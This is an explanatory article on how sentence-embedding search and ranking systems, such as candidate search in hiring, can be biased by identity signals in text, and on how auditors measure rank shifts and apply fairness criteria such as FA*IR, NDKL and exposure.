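# Fairness and bias in search and ranking systems built on sentence embeddings

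## How embedding-based search works and how identity enters it

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that represents a sentence or a longer document. A neural network called the embedding model computes the numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is treated as the coordinates of a point, similar texts lie close together. A search engine can then answer a query by turning it into a point and returning the documents nearest to it. Web search engines, job sites and chatbots that look things up before they answer all use this method. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026), which describes LinkedIn's live people search and job search, calls it the dominant approach to large-scale search by meaning.

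Texts by and about people also reveal a good deal about who those people are. A first name or a turn of dialect slightly changes the numbers in a text's embedding, which can be enough to change who ranks first. *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2024) reports that audits of software that ranks job candidates have found such effects. They could arise, for example, when a recruiter at a staffing agency searches a large database of candidate profiles for a lorry driver. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this kind of search at the staffing company ManpowerGroup.

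### From query to ranked list

The embedding model encodes every profile in the database once, before the recruiter types anything, and the system stores the results. When a job order arrives, the model only has to encode that text. The ManpowerGroup model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a vector for each token based on the tokens around it, and averages these into a single vector of 768 numbers. Every token therefore contributes to the final embedding, including the candidate's first name if the text contains it.

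The part of the system that selects documents for a query is the retriever, and a retriever that does so by comparing embeddings is a dense retriever. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a query vector **q** and a document vector **d** it is

$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{d}\|}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

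Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Many systems first scale all vectors to length 1, so the similarity is just the sum of the products of their matching entries. With made-up vectors of two numbers each, a query at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96 to a candidate's profile at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 to a profile at (1, 0), so the first profile ranks higher. A score of 0.96 doesn't mean that the candidate is 96% suitable, because the usual training methods optimize the order of the scores and put little constraint on their absolute level.

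The retriever sorts the profiles by score and returns the top *k*. LinkedIn's retriever returns the top 1,000 from as many as 1.3 billion documents. Its hardware is fast enough to compare the query with every document, but many other systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which skips most of the comparisons and occasionally misses a close match. The recruiter will look at far fewer than 1,000 results. *Fairness in Search Systems* (Fang, Singh and Tao, 2024) cites eye-tracking studies showing that people concentrate on the first few items in a list, more or less regardless of how good those items are.

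Working systems combine cosine similarity with other steps, and an auditor has to know what they are. ManpowerGroup's system drops candidates who live outside a set radius, who aren't available on the dates in question or whom the client has excluded. LinkedIn's adds weighted terms to the cosine for factors such as how close two members are in the network and how popular a profile is. A system may also change the text before encoding it. At ManpowerGroup, a language model first rewrites each résumé in English under fixed headings for role, skills, expertise, education and domains, and the embedding model encodes the rewritten version. An audit that feeds raw résumés to the same embedding model would not test the system the company runs, and it could overestimate or underestimate the bias, depending on what the rewriting removes.

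A second model, the re-ranker, often reorders the retriever's results. It is typically a cross-encoder, which takes the query and one document together as a single input and predicts how relevant the document is to the query. Because it can relate each word of the job order to each word of the profile, it tends to be more accurate than a comparison of two finished vectors, but it is also slower. Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury (2026), in *Domain-specific Information Retrieval*, point out that running one over a whole index would take millions of predictions while the user waits. Search engines therefore apply it only to the documents the retriever has selected, so it can't bring back a profile that the retriever left out. On LinkedIn, a small language model reorders the top 250 results, but the average depth falls to 130 at busy times. A profile in 200th place may therefore be re-ranked only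 when traffic is low.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model uses the retrieved documents to write an answer. A recruiter might ask a chatbot for the five best drivers near Lyon and get a paragraph on each. Which documents are retrieved matters at least as much here as in a search that shows its results, since the recruiter may never see the list of retrieved documents.

### What keyword search does differently

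The older search method matches shared words, and its standard formula is BM25. A profile's BM25 score is a sum over the words in the query. A word adds more the more often the profile uses it and the fewer other profiles contain it, with a correction for profile length. A word missing from the profile adds nothing. BM25 is therefore dependable for exact terms, such as the French licence code "permis CE", but poor at paraphrase. For example, "conducteur PL" and "heavy goods vehicle driver" name the same job but share no words. A dense retriever can place those two phrases close together, but it may give too little weight to a short code.

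Many systems run both and merge the lists. ManpowerGroup uses reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the scores and works from the ranks alone:

$$\mathrm{RRF}(d)=\sum_{r}\frac{1}{60+\mathrm{rank}_r(d)}$$

Here *r* runs over the retrievers, and 60 is the usual constant. A profile ranked tenth on both lists scores 2/70, or about 0.029. One ranked first on one list and fiftieth on the other scores lower, at 1/61 + 1/110, or about 0.025. A hybrid system can therefore reduce a skew in the embeddings when the keyword list doesn't share it, but it won't reliably remove it.

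More of a candidate's text affects the score in a dense retriever than in BM25, including words that signal identity. If a recruiter searches for a licence code and a job title, a candidate's first name has almost no effect on the BM25 score, because the query doesn't contain it. But a dense retriever averages the name into the text's embedding whatever the query is.

### How training sets the distances

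Embedding models get their sense of similarity from contrastive training. It starts from pairs of texts that a person, a record or another model has marked as relevant to each other, such as a job order and a résumé that suited it. Training adjusts the network so that the two members of a pair move together, while the other texts in the same batch, which serve as wrong answers, move away. In the usual formula, InfoNCE, the loss for a query *q* with right answer *d*⁺ is

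$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(q,d^{+})/\tau}}{\sum_{d}e^{\cos(q,d)/\tau}}$$

where the sum covers the right answer and all the wrong ones, and the temperature τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in score. The loss is small only when the right answer scores well above the rest, and the wrong answers with the highest scores get the hardest push. As *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* (2025) sets out, training generally has two stages. The first uses loosely matched pairs; the second uses better labels and "hard negatives", wrong answers that look right.

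This formula does not distinguish skills from anything else the matching résumés have in common. ManpowerGroup's pairs came from North American hiring records and matched each job order with the résumé of a candidate who had progressed in the hiring process, so a candidate whom clients always turned down never appeared as a right answer. Yashwant and colleagues call these outcomes noisy proxies for fit, since they also depended on client preferences and on whether candidates turned up. If clients had mostly chosen men as drivers, for example, phrases more common in men's résumés would have appeared often in the right answers for driving jobs, and training might have moved those phrases closer to those jobs. This case is hypothetical, and whether a particular model has learned such an association would have to be measured. LinkedIn's labels come from a large language model that grades search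 results against company policy, so patterns in its training pairs would come from that model and policy as well as from the searches and profiles.

### The identity signals a text can carry

An identity signal is anything in a text that points to a social group. The most obvious kind is an explicit descriptor, such as a candidate calling herself Vietnamese Australian in her profile. *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study using résumés for jobs in Sydney, grades cues of ethnic background by how openly they reveal it, from explicit cues through community ties to subtle hints.

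A name such as "Fatima" suggests a gender and, less reliably, a religion and a family history. Removing the name field may not remove these signals, because an email address or a link to a personal page often repeats the name.

Pronouns reveal a candidate's gender when someone writes about them in the third person ("she managed the depot"). In many languages, nouns do too. German has *Kaufmann* for a man in a commercial occupation and *Kauffrau* for a woman, and *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) had to replace such gendered forms by rule after removing names and contact details. These forms also cause a problem in keyword search, where a recruiter who types *Kaufmann* gets no match on a profile that contains only *Kauffrau* unless the system treats the two as one word.

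Dialect shows in spelling and grammar. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) compare health questions in White Mainstream English with versions in African American Language. One question about kidney function opens "Hi doctor, how can the renal function be monitored" in the first version and "Hi docta, how might can that renal functions be monitored" in the second. Software produced the second version by adding dialect features, and it sounds artificial, but the medical content is the same. Here the identity signal is in the query and is about the person searching. Profiles also contain dialect wherever candidates write freely about themselves.

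Proxies are harder to spot because they appear to be about something else. The classic example is schools. Mujtaba and Mahapatra recount how Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which had no gender field, could infer gender from all-female and all-male colleges on résumés. The languages a candidate lists can indicate ethnicity, and ordinary word choice can indicate gender. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) describes an experiment on letters for a medical residency programme in which the researchers had changed every name and pronoun to the female form. Language models still guessed the applicant's gender correctly 63% of the time, helped by particular adjectives, verbs and nouns. That is a weak signal for any one letter, but it can still affect a ranking of thousands of documents. Word choice can also indicate political views. Someone who asks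 whether a higher minimum wage is a fair way to reduce inequality probably votes differently from someone who asks how many jobs it would destroy.

Proxies are difficult to handle because some of them are relevant to the job. Speaking Vietnamese is a qualification for a post with Vietnamese-speaking clients but irrelevant to driving a lorry at night, so a recruiter cannot use a list of forbidden words to determine whether it matters for a particular job.

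### Who can be wronged, and in what way

Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, distinguish three roles among the people a search can affect. Providers are the people whose items the system ranks, such as the candidates in the recruiter's search. Consumers are the people who search, here the recruiter. When a candidate searches for vacancies, the employers are the providers and the candidate is the consumer. Subjects are the people whom the results describe, whether or not they have anything in the database. Ekstrand and colleagues mention a search page that showed a row of "Famous Cherokee Indians", most of whom had no documented Cherokee ancestry. The page did little harm to the celebrities it listed, but it misinformed readers about the Cherokee, who did not have to be searching or ranked to be misrepresented.

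A single search can harm both the people being ranked and the person searching. If candidates from an ethnic minority sit low in a recruiter's list, they lose interviews, and the recruiter may come to believe that such candidates are rarer than they are. Fixing the ranking for some candidates moves others down the list, whereas improving results for one searcher usually takes nothing away from other searchers.

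*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) uses a distinction that most of the field has adopted, between allocative (or allocational) and representational harms. An allocative harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. A representational harm occurs when a system shows a group less favourably than others, demeans it or leaves it out altogether. The qualified driver who never reaches the recruiter's first page suffers an allocative harm. An image search for "CEO" that returns mostly men, an example used by Fang and colleagues, does representational harm to women, whether or not any particular woman loses a job because of it.

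Worse service for some searchers fits this scheme badly, and researchers classify it differently. Tang and colleagues count poorer answers to health questions in African American Language as an allocative harm, because they mean unequal access to health information. Blodgett and colleagues list differences in performance between groups among the representational harms. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) puts them in a separate category, "capability fairness". Allocative harm seems the most natural label when a bad result causes the searcher a definite loss, as a wrong answer about dialysis would. An audit report is clear under any of these labels if it states which searchers were harmed and what they lost.

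People can also easily mistake evidence of one harm for evidence of the other. Of the 146 papers on bias in language technology that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 30 gave allocative harms as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce one. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite effects on hiring that nobody had measured. Ekstrand and colleagues rightly note that a stereotyped pattern inside the embeddings may lead to either kind of harm, or other parts of the system may compensate for it. In the recruiter's case, whether a skewed vector keeps a driver from getting the job depends on how far it moves his profile down the list and on which other candidates are ranked near him.

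## How an identity signal changes a document's rank

Suppose an auditor changes one word in a lorry driver's profile, such as his first name, and leaves the rest alone. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. The embedding model turns the original into a vector **d** and the altered version into a slightly different vector **d′**. Every other profile keeps its vector, and so does the recruiter's query **q**. If all vectors have length 1, the driver's score changes by

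$$\Delta s=\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}'-\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}=\mathbf{q}\cdot(\mathbf{d}'-\mathbf{d})$$

The difference **d′** − **d** depends only on the profile and the changed word, but its effect on the score also depends on the query. In another made-up example with two-number vectors, changing the name moves a profile from (0.8, 0.6) to roughly (0.82, 0.57). The score then falls by 0.012, from 0.96 to 0.948, for a query at (0.6, 0.8), but rises by 0.02 for a query at (1, 0). A name can therefore lower a candidate's score in a search for one job and raise it for another, and an average over many job orders could hide both effects.

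The formula also saves work, because an auditor can encode an altered profile once and then calculate its score change for thousands of stored queries. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI agents, uses the same arithmetic to calculate, without rerunning the search, how scores would change if the queries were altered.

A high similarity between the two versions doesn't guarantee a small change in score. The distance between two vectors of length 1 is √(2 − 2cos(**d**, **d′**)), which is also the largest score change that any query could produce. At a similarity of 0.99, this is 0.14. If the difference between the vectors pointed in a random direction relative to the query, a typical change with 768 numbers per vector would be only about 0.005. But the direction may not be random, for example because a shift towards female names is also a shift away from job orders for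 drivers.

### From a score change to a rank shift

A profile's rank is one plus the number of profiles that score higher. If its score drops from *s* to *s′*, it falls behind exactly those competitors whose scores lie in between:

$$\text{rank shift}=\#\{j: s'<s_j<s\}$$

*Local Stability of Rankings* (Campbell, 2026) defines an item's position change in the same way, by altering that item alone and counting how far it moves. Campbell uses the term "dense region" for a stretch of a ranking where items have similar scores. In his invented table of computer science departments, the top department would fall to third place if it had four fewer publications on computer systems. It would need 17 fewer to fall to fourth, because the top three have similar scores and the rest score much lower.

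For a large database, the distribution of scores gives a good estimate of the count. If *N* is the number of profiles, *F*(*s*) the share of them scoring below *s*, and *f* the density of scores, then

$$\text{rank shift}\approx N\,[F(s)-F(s')]\approx N f(s)\,(s-s')$$

where the last step holds for small drops. Take 10,000 profiles whose scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A score of 0.70 is two standard deviations above the mean, and 2.28% of profiles score higher, which puts it at about rank 228. At 0.69, or 1.8 standard deviations, 3.59% score higher and the rank is about 360. The same drop of 0.01 costs very different numbers of places elsewhere in the list:

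| Score before | Score after | Rank before | Rank after | Places lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.77 | 2 or 3 | 4 or 5 | about 2 |
| 0.70 | 0.69 | 228 | 360 | about 132 |
| 0.60 | 0.59 | about 5,000 | about 5,790 | about 790 |

The number of places lost also grows with the size of the database. In a pool of 100 profiles with the same spread of scores, the drop from 0.70 to 0.69 would lower a profile by little more than one place. Real scores may not follow a normal curve, so an auditor with access to the scores should count the competitors that fall between the old score and the new one.

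A change of 0.01 in the cosine similarity between a query and a document is not unusual. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) reports that moving the passage that answers a query to another place in the same document changed the cosine by 0.002 in one model and by 0.029 in another. The cosines lay roughly between 0.57 and 0.69. An auditor who inserts a sentence about a candidate's background should therefore also test the effect of an irrelevant sentence in the same place.

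In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) audited a hiring system by giving synthetic candidates nine combinations of signals of sex, age, place of residence, language and disability. Depending on the combination, the average score rose by 0.0013 to 0.0074, and candidates moved an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places in pools of 100. They conclude that stable scores do not mean stable ranks. The formula supports that, but the two averages are not quite comparable, because rises and falls cancel out in the average score change, whereas the average rank change counts every move as positive. Yashwant and colleagues also ranked each altered profile only against others with the same alteration, so their figures don't show how far one candidate would move if only that candidate's profile changed.

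### Why two places can matter more than 132

If a recruiter looks at the top ten profiles, a fall from tenth to twelfth takes a candidate off her page, while a fall from rank 228 to rank 360 doesn't change what she sees. In the example above, neighbouring scores around tenth place are only about 0.0015 apart, so a drop of 0.003 is enough to move a candidate from tenth to twelfth.

A fall in rank can also matter when the document stays on the same page of results, because searchers give less attention to each further result. Reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on, is a rough measure of this. A fall from third to fifth lowers it by 0.13, about 80 times as much as a fall from 228th to 360th. *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers* (2026) derives a similar result for random changes of rank, in which documents near the top can lose the most.

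However, profiles can also be cut off before the recruiter's page. If a re-ranker takes only the top 250, a profile at rank 228 could still end up in the top ten, but one at rank 360 could not. An auditor should therefore report how many profiles cross the cut-off at each stage, as well as the average rank shift.

### What happens inside the embedding model

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) examined the internals of five embedding models to find which parts turn a gendered word into a difference in score. They used 118 gender-neutral web queries from the Grep-BiasIR dataset. Each query has a relevant and a non-relevant document, both in male, female and neutral versions. For the query "career opportunities nurse", the relevant document recommends nursing to men, to women or to "you".

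Many documents scored about the same in their neutral, male and female versions. Where the scores differed, both gendered versions tended to score below the neutral one, and the female version below the male one. Comparing only the male and female versions would therefore miss the gap between the gendered versions and the neutral one.

To locate the cause, Chen and colleagues first used activation patching. Activations are the intermediate numbers a neural network computes before producing its output. They ran a model on two versions of a document and saved the activations. They then ran the lower-scoring version again, replacing one of its activations with the matching one from the higher-scoring version. If the score rises, that activation carries some of the difference between the versions.

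Activation patching measures a component's total effect through all routes in the network, while path patching isolates one route. The researchers alter a sending component, record how this changes one later receiving component, and then rerun the original text with only the receiver changed. Any remaining effect must have passed from the sender through that receiver. Their effect measure gives little weight to pairs of documents with nearly equal scores, so its values are not percentages of the score gap explained.

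Both methods require the two versions to line up token by token. Chen and colleagues therefore swapped some words for synonyms, padded others with filler, and left out gendered terms that were proper names. Their results are for words such as "women" and "males" and may not hold for first names, the most common signal in hiring audits.

An embedding model first looks up a stored vector for each token, called the input embedding, and then updates these vectors in a series of layers. Replacing the gendered word's vector had an effect even before any layer had updated it, so the difference was already present in the word's stored vector.

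Where the signal went next depended on how the model produced its final embedding. Three of the models use the vector of a marker token placed at the start of the text. In their later layers, the effect faded at the gendered word and grew at the marker, which suggests that the signal moved from the word to the marker. The other two models average all the token vectors, as ManpowerGroup's does. In these, the signal largely stayed with the gendered word until the averaging mixed it into the embedding.

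Path patching then traced the signal to a few attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. In the six-layer DistilBERT models, five heads in the last two layers carried the signal, and the two strongest were in the final layer. MiniLM was an exception, with weaker effects spread over more heads. As a check, Chen and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over the whole dataset. This narrowed the score gaps, most of all between male and female versions, so the heads help cause the gaps.

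But switching off the heads did not narrow the largest gaps between gendered and neutral versions, where the neutral word also appeared in the query. For "when is a partner too tall?", for example, a document that contains "partner" matches the query better than one that contains "husband", and the model may score it higher for that reason alone. Switching off the heads had a more even effect when the researchers left out such documents. The same heads also gave more weight to words shared with the query in relevant documents than in non-relevant ones. They seem to gather several kinds of information about a text, including gender and the words that make it match a search. An auditor can check whether the swapped word appears in the query before calling a score gap bias.

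### Two attempts to steer the signal

Chen and colleagues also tried to change the scores by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it encodes a text. They computed the vector as the average difference in activations between two versions of the relevant documents, multiplied it by strengths from −5 to 5, and tested the result on 100 documents.

When Chen and colleagues added the vector to the input embedding of the gendered word, the gap between male and female versions shrank towards zero whether the strength was positive or negative. That might be useful to someone who only wants to remove the gap, but a vector that moved documents along a gender scale should have favoured one gender at positive strengths and the other at negative strengths. They acknowledge that the vector may only have added noise that masked the gendered word.

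Steering the late attention heads shifted the scores in a chosen direction. In the averaging DistilBERT model, a steering strength of 5 favoured female versions and −5 favoured male ones. This is better evidence of control, and steering needs no retraining. However, these heads also help match terms, so steering them could make the model worse at finding relevant documents. The researchers reported the score gaps and how often each version scored higher, but not how well the steered models searched.

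There are other reasons not to rely on steering yet. The vectors and the test documents came from one dataset, and the researchers compared pairs of scores without ranking the documents among competitors, so the size of the rank shifts is unknown. All five models are small, and larger embedding models may handle gender differently. The study did not cover race or age. The researchers also did not settle the role of the feed-forward blocks, the layers' other main components, though early results suggested they might matter too.

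### Where the associations come from

Patching can show how a trained model passes on a gender signal, but not how the model learned it. One likely source is the training text. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, using word embeddings, an older method that gives every word a single fixed vector. They trained the vectors on 20 years of *New York Times* articles and measured how much closer science words lay to male words than to female words, compared with arts words. They then estimated how much each article contributed to this association, removed the 10,000 articles that contributed most, and retrained the vectors.

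Those articles made up less than 1% of the collection, but removing them cut the association in word2vec, a common type of word embedding, from 1.35 to 0.11 standard deviations. Removing randomly chosen articles rarely made a significant difference. Many of the influential articles, including obituaries, were about male scientists and engineers. This shows that skewed text is one cause of gender associations in word embeddings.

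For newer models, the evidence is mostly indirect. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate and Slaughter (2025) compared 131 image-and-text embedding models trained contrastively, as sentence embedding models are. The training data predicted how biased a model was, but the researchers used existing models and did not retrain any on altered data.

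Bias in word vectors can carry over into a search system. Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, trained four ranking models twice, once starting from random word vectors and once from vectors pre-trained on general text. They then counted male and female words in the top results for gender-neutral queries. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the pre-trained vectors either increased the lean towards male words or left it unchanged. This supports the idea that the bias transfers, but the comparisons overlap heavily because they apply several measures and cut-offs to the same four models.

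Another possible source is the relevance judgments used in training, in which people mark which documents answer which queries. MS MARCO, a common training set for retrievers, is a large collection of queries from Microsoft's search engine Bing, with passages that people marked as relevant. Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Relevance Judgement Datasets*, used a classifier to label 51,827 of its queries as male, female or neutral. They took 1,405 of each kind and counted words from psychological categories in the passages judged relevant. Passages for female queries contained more words about anxiety and sadness, and those for male queries contained more about anger, power and achievement.

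This establishes a skew in the judgments but not its source. The classifier was trained on examples that label "earliest pregnancy symptoms" as a female query, and a good answer to that query may well mention anxiety. Bigdeli and colleagues did not separate such differences in subject from prejudice among the people judging. There is some evidence that prejudice could contribute. Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?*, asked people to rate search results with different gender wording and found differences in the average ratings. Such differences could produce a skew, but the study does not show that they produced the one in MS MARCO.

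The 2021 study also didn't train a ranker, so it could not show that the skew affects search results. In *De-Biasing Relevance Judgements for Fair Ranking*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues later balanced the judgments with matched pairs of male and female queries and trained rankers on them. The rankers showed less gender bias and were still as good at finding relevant documents. Because the experiment changed the judgments, this is good evidence that they are a cause of bias in the rankers tested. It is not known how much they contribute to the associations in a dense retriever, compared with the text it learned from earlier. *Addressing gender-related performance disparities in neural rankers* also finds that male queries in MS MARCO are more closely associated with their relevant documents than female queries are, and proposes this as a reason rankers perform differently on the two groups.

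How often a word appears in the training text may also matter, regardless of the words around it. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosine similarity between word vectors from BERT, a widely used language model, understates how similar people think frequent words are. They traced the error to word frequency and conjectured that it arises because frequent and rare words occupy differently shaped regions of the space, but their formal argument covers only two dimensions. *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023) argues that this reasoning does not extend to the hundreds of dimensions in real models, and suggests that the error may instead arise because frequent words have longer vectors.

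A candidate's name could affect how their document ranks. In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) found that white men's names were the most frequent in the training text of four language models, and that in BERT rarer minority names had stronger associations with unpleasant words. They argued that the models had fitted rare names too closely to the few contexts where they appeared. In *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, Wolfe (2022) reported a coding error and withdrew one of the findings behind that explanation.

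Rare names also tend to break into several tokens, which makes it hard to separate the effects of frequency and ethnicity. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, compared names with the same number of tokens and found that BERT still treated Black and white women's names differently in questions about social situations. The number of tokens also affected how BERT treated names when race and gender were held constant. In a retriever that averages token vectors, a name split into three tokens would contribute three vectors instead of one, so it could shift the embedding more. This is still a hypothesis, because An and Rudinger tested question answering, not search.

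## Choosing a fairness criterion

An auditor who can measure rank shifts still has to decide which shifts are unfair. Researchers have proposed many fairness criteria, but *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (2026) notes that there is no clear rule for choosing among them. The choice matters because the same ranking can pass some criteria and fail others.

Suppose a search returns ten equally qualified lorry drivers, five from group A and five from group B, in this order:

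A A B A A B A B B B

Candidates from group A hold four of the first five places, even though all ten candidates would do the job equally well.

### Keeping the rank when the signal changes

A ranking has counterfactual invariance if a document keeps its place when only its identity signal changes. For a profile *d*, an altered version *d′* and a query *q*, this means

$$\mathrm{rank}(d',q)=\mathrm{rank}(d,q)$$

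for every profile and query in the test, with all competitors left as they were. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, calculate ranks in this way for pairs of invented freelancer profiles. The comparison shows whether a candidate would have held the same place if the text had pointed to a different group. Auditors don't need to know anyone's real group, because they write the signals themselves.

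Exact equality is too strict in practice because almost any edit moves a profile a little. Jouanneau and colleagues therefore measure how far profiles move on average and whether the moves favour one group. They also check how often both versions of a profile reach the top *k* when at least one of them does.

The main weakness of the counterfactual test is that changing one signal leaves all the others in place. The pairs in this benchmark differ in pronouns, job titles and grammatical endings, but not in career gaps, and Jouanneau and colleagues warn that a good result is not evidence that a model is fair. In the example of the ten drivers, suppose the system starts everyone at 0.90 and subtracts 0.01 for each month out of work, and the drivers' gaps run from zero months for the first to nine for the last. The gap then averages 2.8 months for group A and 6.2 for group B. Changing a driver's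 name does not affect the score, so the ranking passes the test perfectly, although group B has most of the worst places for a reason unrelated to driving.

### Counting who reaches the top

The impact ratio does register this gap. It divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selected from B}\,/\,\text{all B}}{\text{selected from A}\,/\,\text{all A}}$$

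If the recruiter calls the first five drivers, she calls four of the five A candidates and one of the five B candidates. The ratio of the two groups' selection rates is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, far below the four-fifths threshold used in US employment law.

The impact ratio is easy to explain, but it depends heavily on the cut-off. In the same list it is 0 for the top two, 0.5 for the top three and 0.6 for the top eight. An auditor should therefore fix *k* before looking at the results, for example at the number of profiles that recruiters usually open. The ratio also doesn't account for qualifications or chance. With five places to fill, a lopsided result could easily be due to luck.

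Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, deal with chance by means of a statistical test. They compare the ranking with one in which a weighted coin toss decides, for each place, whether the next candidate comes from the protected group. The auditor sets the coin's probability *p*, which is the minimum share the group should have. If *b*ᵢ is the number of protected candidates in the first *i* places, the ranking passes when

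$$F(b_i;\,i,\,p)>\alpha_c\quad\text{for every } i \text{ up to } k$$

where *F* is the probability of getting *b*ᵢ or fewer protected candidates in *i* tosses. The threshold α_c is stricter than the usual significance level, because checking every length of list gives many chances of a false alarm.

With *p* at 0.5 and a significance level of 0.1, the list must contain at least one B candidate in the first four places, two in the first seven and three in the first nine. The drivers' list has one, two and four in those places, so it passes even without the correction for repeated checks. If a fair coin toss decided the group for each place, the top five would contain at most one B candidate 19% of the time.

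The coin-toss model also assumes an endless supply of candidates, but a real pool runs out. In *hyperFA\*IR*, Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) replace the tosses with random draws from the actual pool. The two methods' results start to diverge once the list covers more than about a tenth of the pool. In the drivers' case, the chance of at most one B candidate in the top five falls from 19% with coin tosses to 10% with random draws. The first seven places include all five A candidates, which is even less likely and happens in only 8% of random draws.

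Taken alone, that 8% would make the ranking fail a test at the 10% level. But 36 of the 252 possible orders of five As and five Bs (14%) are at least this unfavourable to B at some list length, so the ranking passes again after correction for repeated checks. Ten candidates are too few for a pass to mean much, and an auditor would have to combine many searches to detect anything but an extreme skew.

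Neither test sets the target share, *p*. Zehlike and colleagues leave it to the user, who might take it from a law, such as Spain's minimum of 40% women among candidates in larger voting districts, or from a voluntary commitment. This choice can determine whether a ranking passes. In January 2017, a search for "economist" on the job platform XING returned one woman followed by nine men. Under the uncorrected test, that list passes with a target of 30% women and fails with a target of 40%.

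For monitoring many searches at once, Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, used a measure called normalized discounted cumulative KL-divergence (NDKL) at LinkedIn:

$$\mathrm{NDKL}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}\sum_{g}D_i(g)\ln\frac{D_i(g)}{D(g)},\qquad Z=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here *D*ᵢ(*g*) is group *g*'s share of the first *i* places and *D*(*g*) is its desired share. The inner sum, the KL-divergence, is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. The outer sum averages this divergence over every value of *i* and gives the top places more weight. Unlike FA\*IR, the measure works with any number of groups and quantifies how far a ranking is from the target.

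The drivers' list has an NDKL of 0.30 if each group should have half the places, but that number is hard to interpret without the range of possible values. For ten places and two equal groups, the best possible value is 0.16 and the worst is 0.48. Zero is impossible because NDKL also evaluates the first place as a list of one, which a single group fills entirely. An auditor should calculate the range for each list, especially when comparing short lists with long ones.

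NDKL also doesn't show which group is underrepresented, since swapping every A and B gives the same value. Geyik and colleagues therefore pair it with skew, the natural logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the top *k* to its desired share. For the top five drivers, skew is −0.92 for B and +0.47 for A.

### Dividing up attention

Counts of who reaches the top treat first place and fifth place as equal. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, instead weight each place by the attention it is likely to get. A group's exposure is the average over its members:

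$$\mathrm{Exposure}(G)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{d\in G}\sum_{j}P_{d,j}\,v_j,\qquad v_j=\frac{1}{\log_2(j+1)}$$

*P*_{d,j} is the probability that document *d* appears in place *j*. In a fixed ranking, it is 1 for the document's actual place and 0 for every other place. The weight *v*ⱼ falls from 1 in first place to 0.5 in third and 0.29 in tenth.

The simplest criterion is equal average exposure for each group. The five A drivers have a total exposure of 2.78 and the five B drivers 1.76, so on average a B driver can expect 37% less attention than an A driver.

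A second version makes exposure proportional to merit:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Exposure}(A)}{\mathrm{Merit}(A)}=\frac{\mathrm{Exposure}(B)}{\mathrm{Merit}(B)}$$

where merit is the group's average relevance to the query. Singh and Joachims illustrate the reason for it with three men whose relevance scores run from 0.81 down to 0.79 and three women whose scores run from 0.78 to 0.76. Ranking by score puts all the women below all the men. A difference of 0.03 in average relevance becomes average exposure of 0.39 for the women and 0.71 for the men.

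Equalizing exposure in this case barely reduces the quality of the employer's results, with a standard measure falling from 3.819 to 3.803. If the women's relevance were close to zero, however, equal exposure would fill half the top places with unsuitable candidates. Proportional exposure avoids that if the relevance scores are right. For the ten drivers, who have equal merit, both versions give the same ratio of 0.63.

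Exposure can disagree with the other measures even in this simple case:

| Order of the ten drivers | Exposure ratio | Impact ratio, top five | NDKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A B A A B A B B B | 0.63 (B lower) | 0.25 (B lower) | 0.30 |
| A B A B A B A B A B | 0.80 (B lower) | 0.67 (B lower) | 0.16 |
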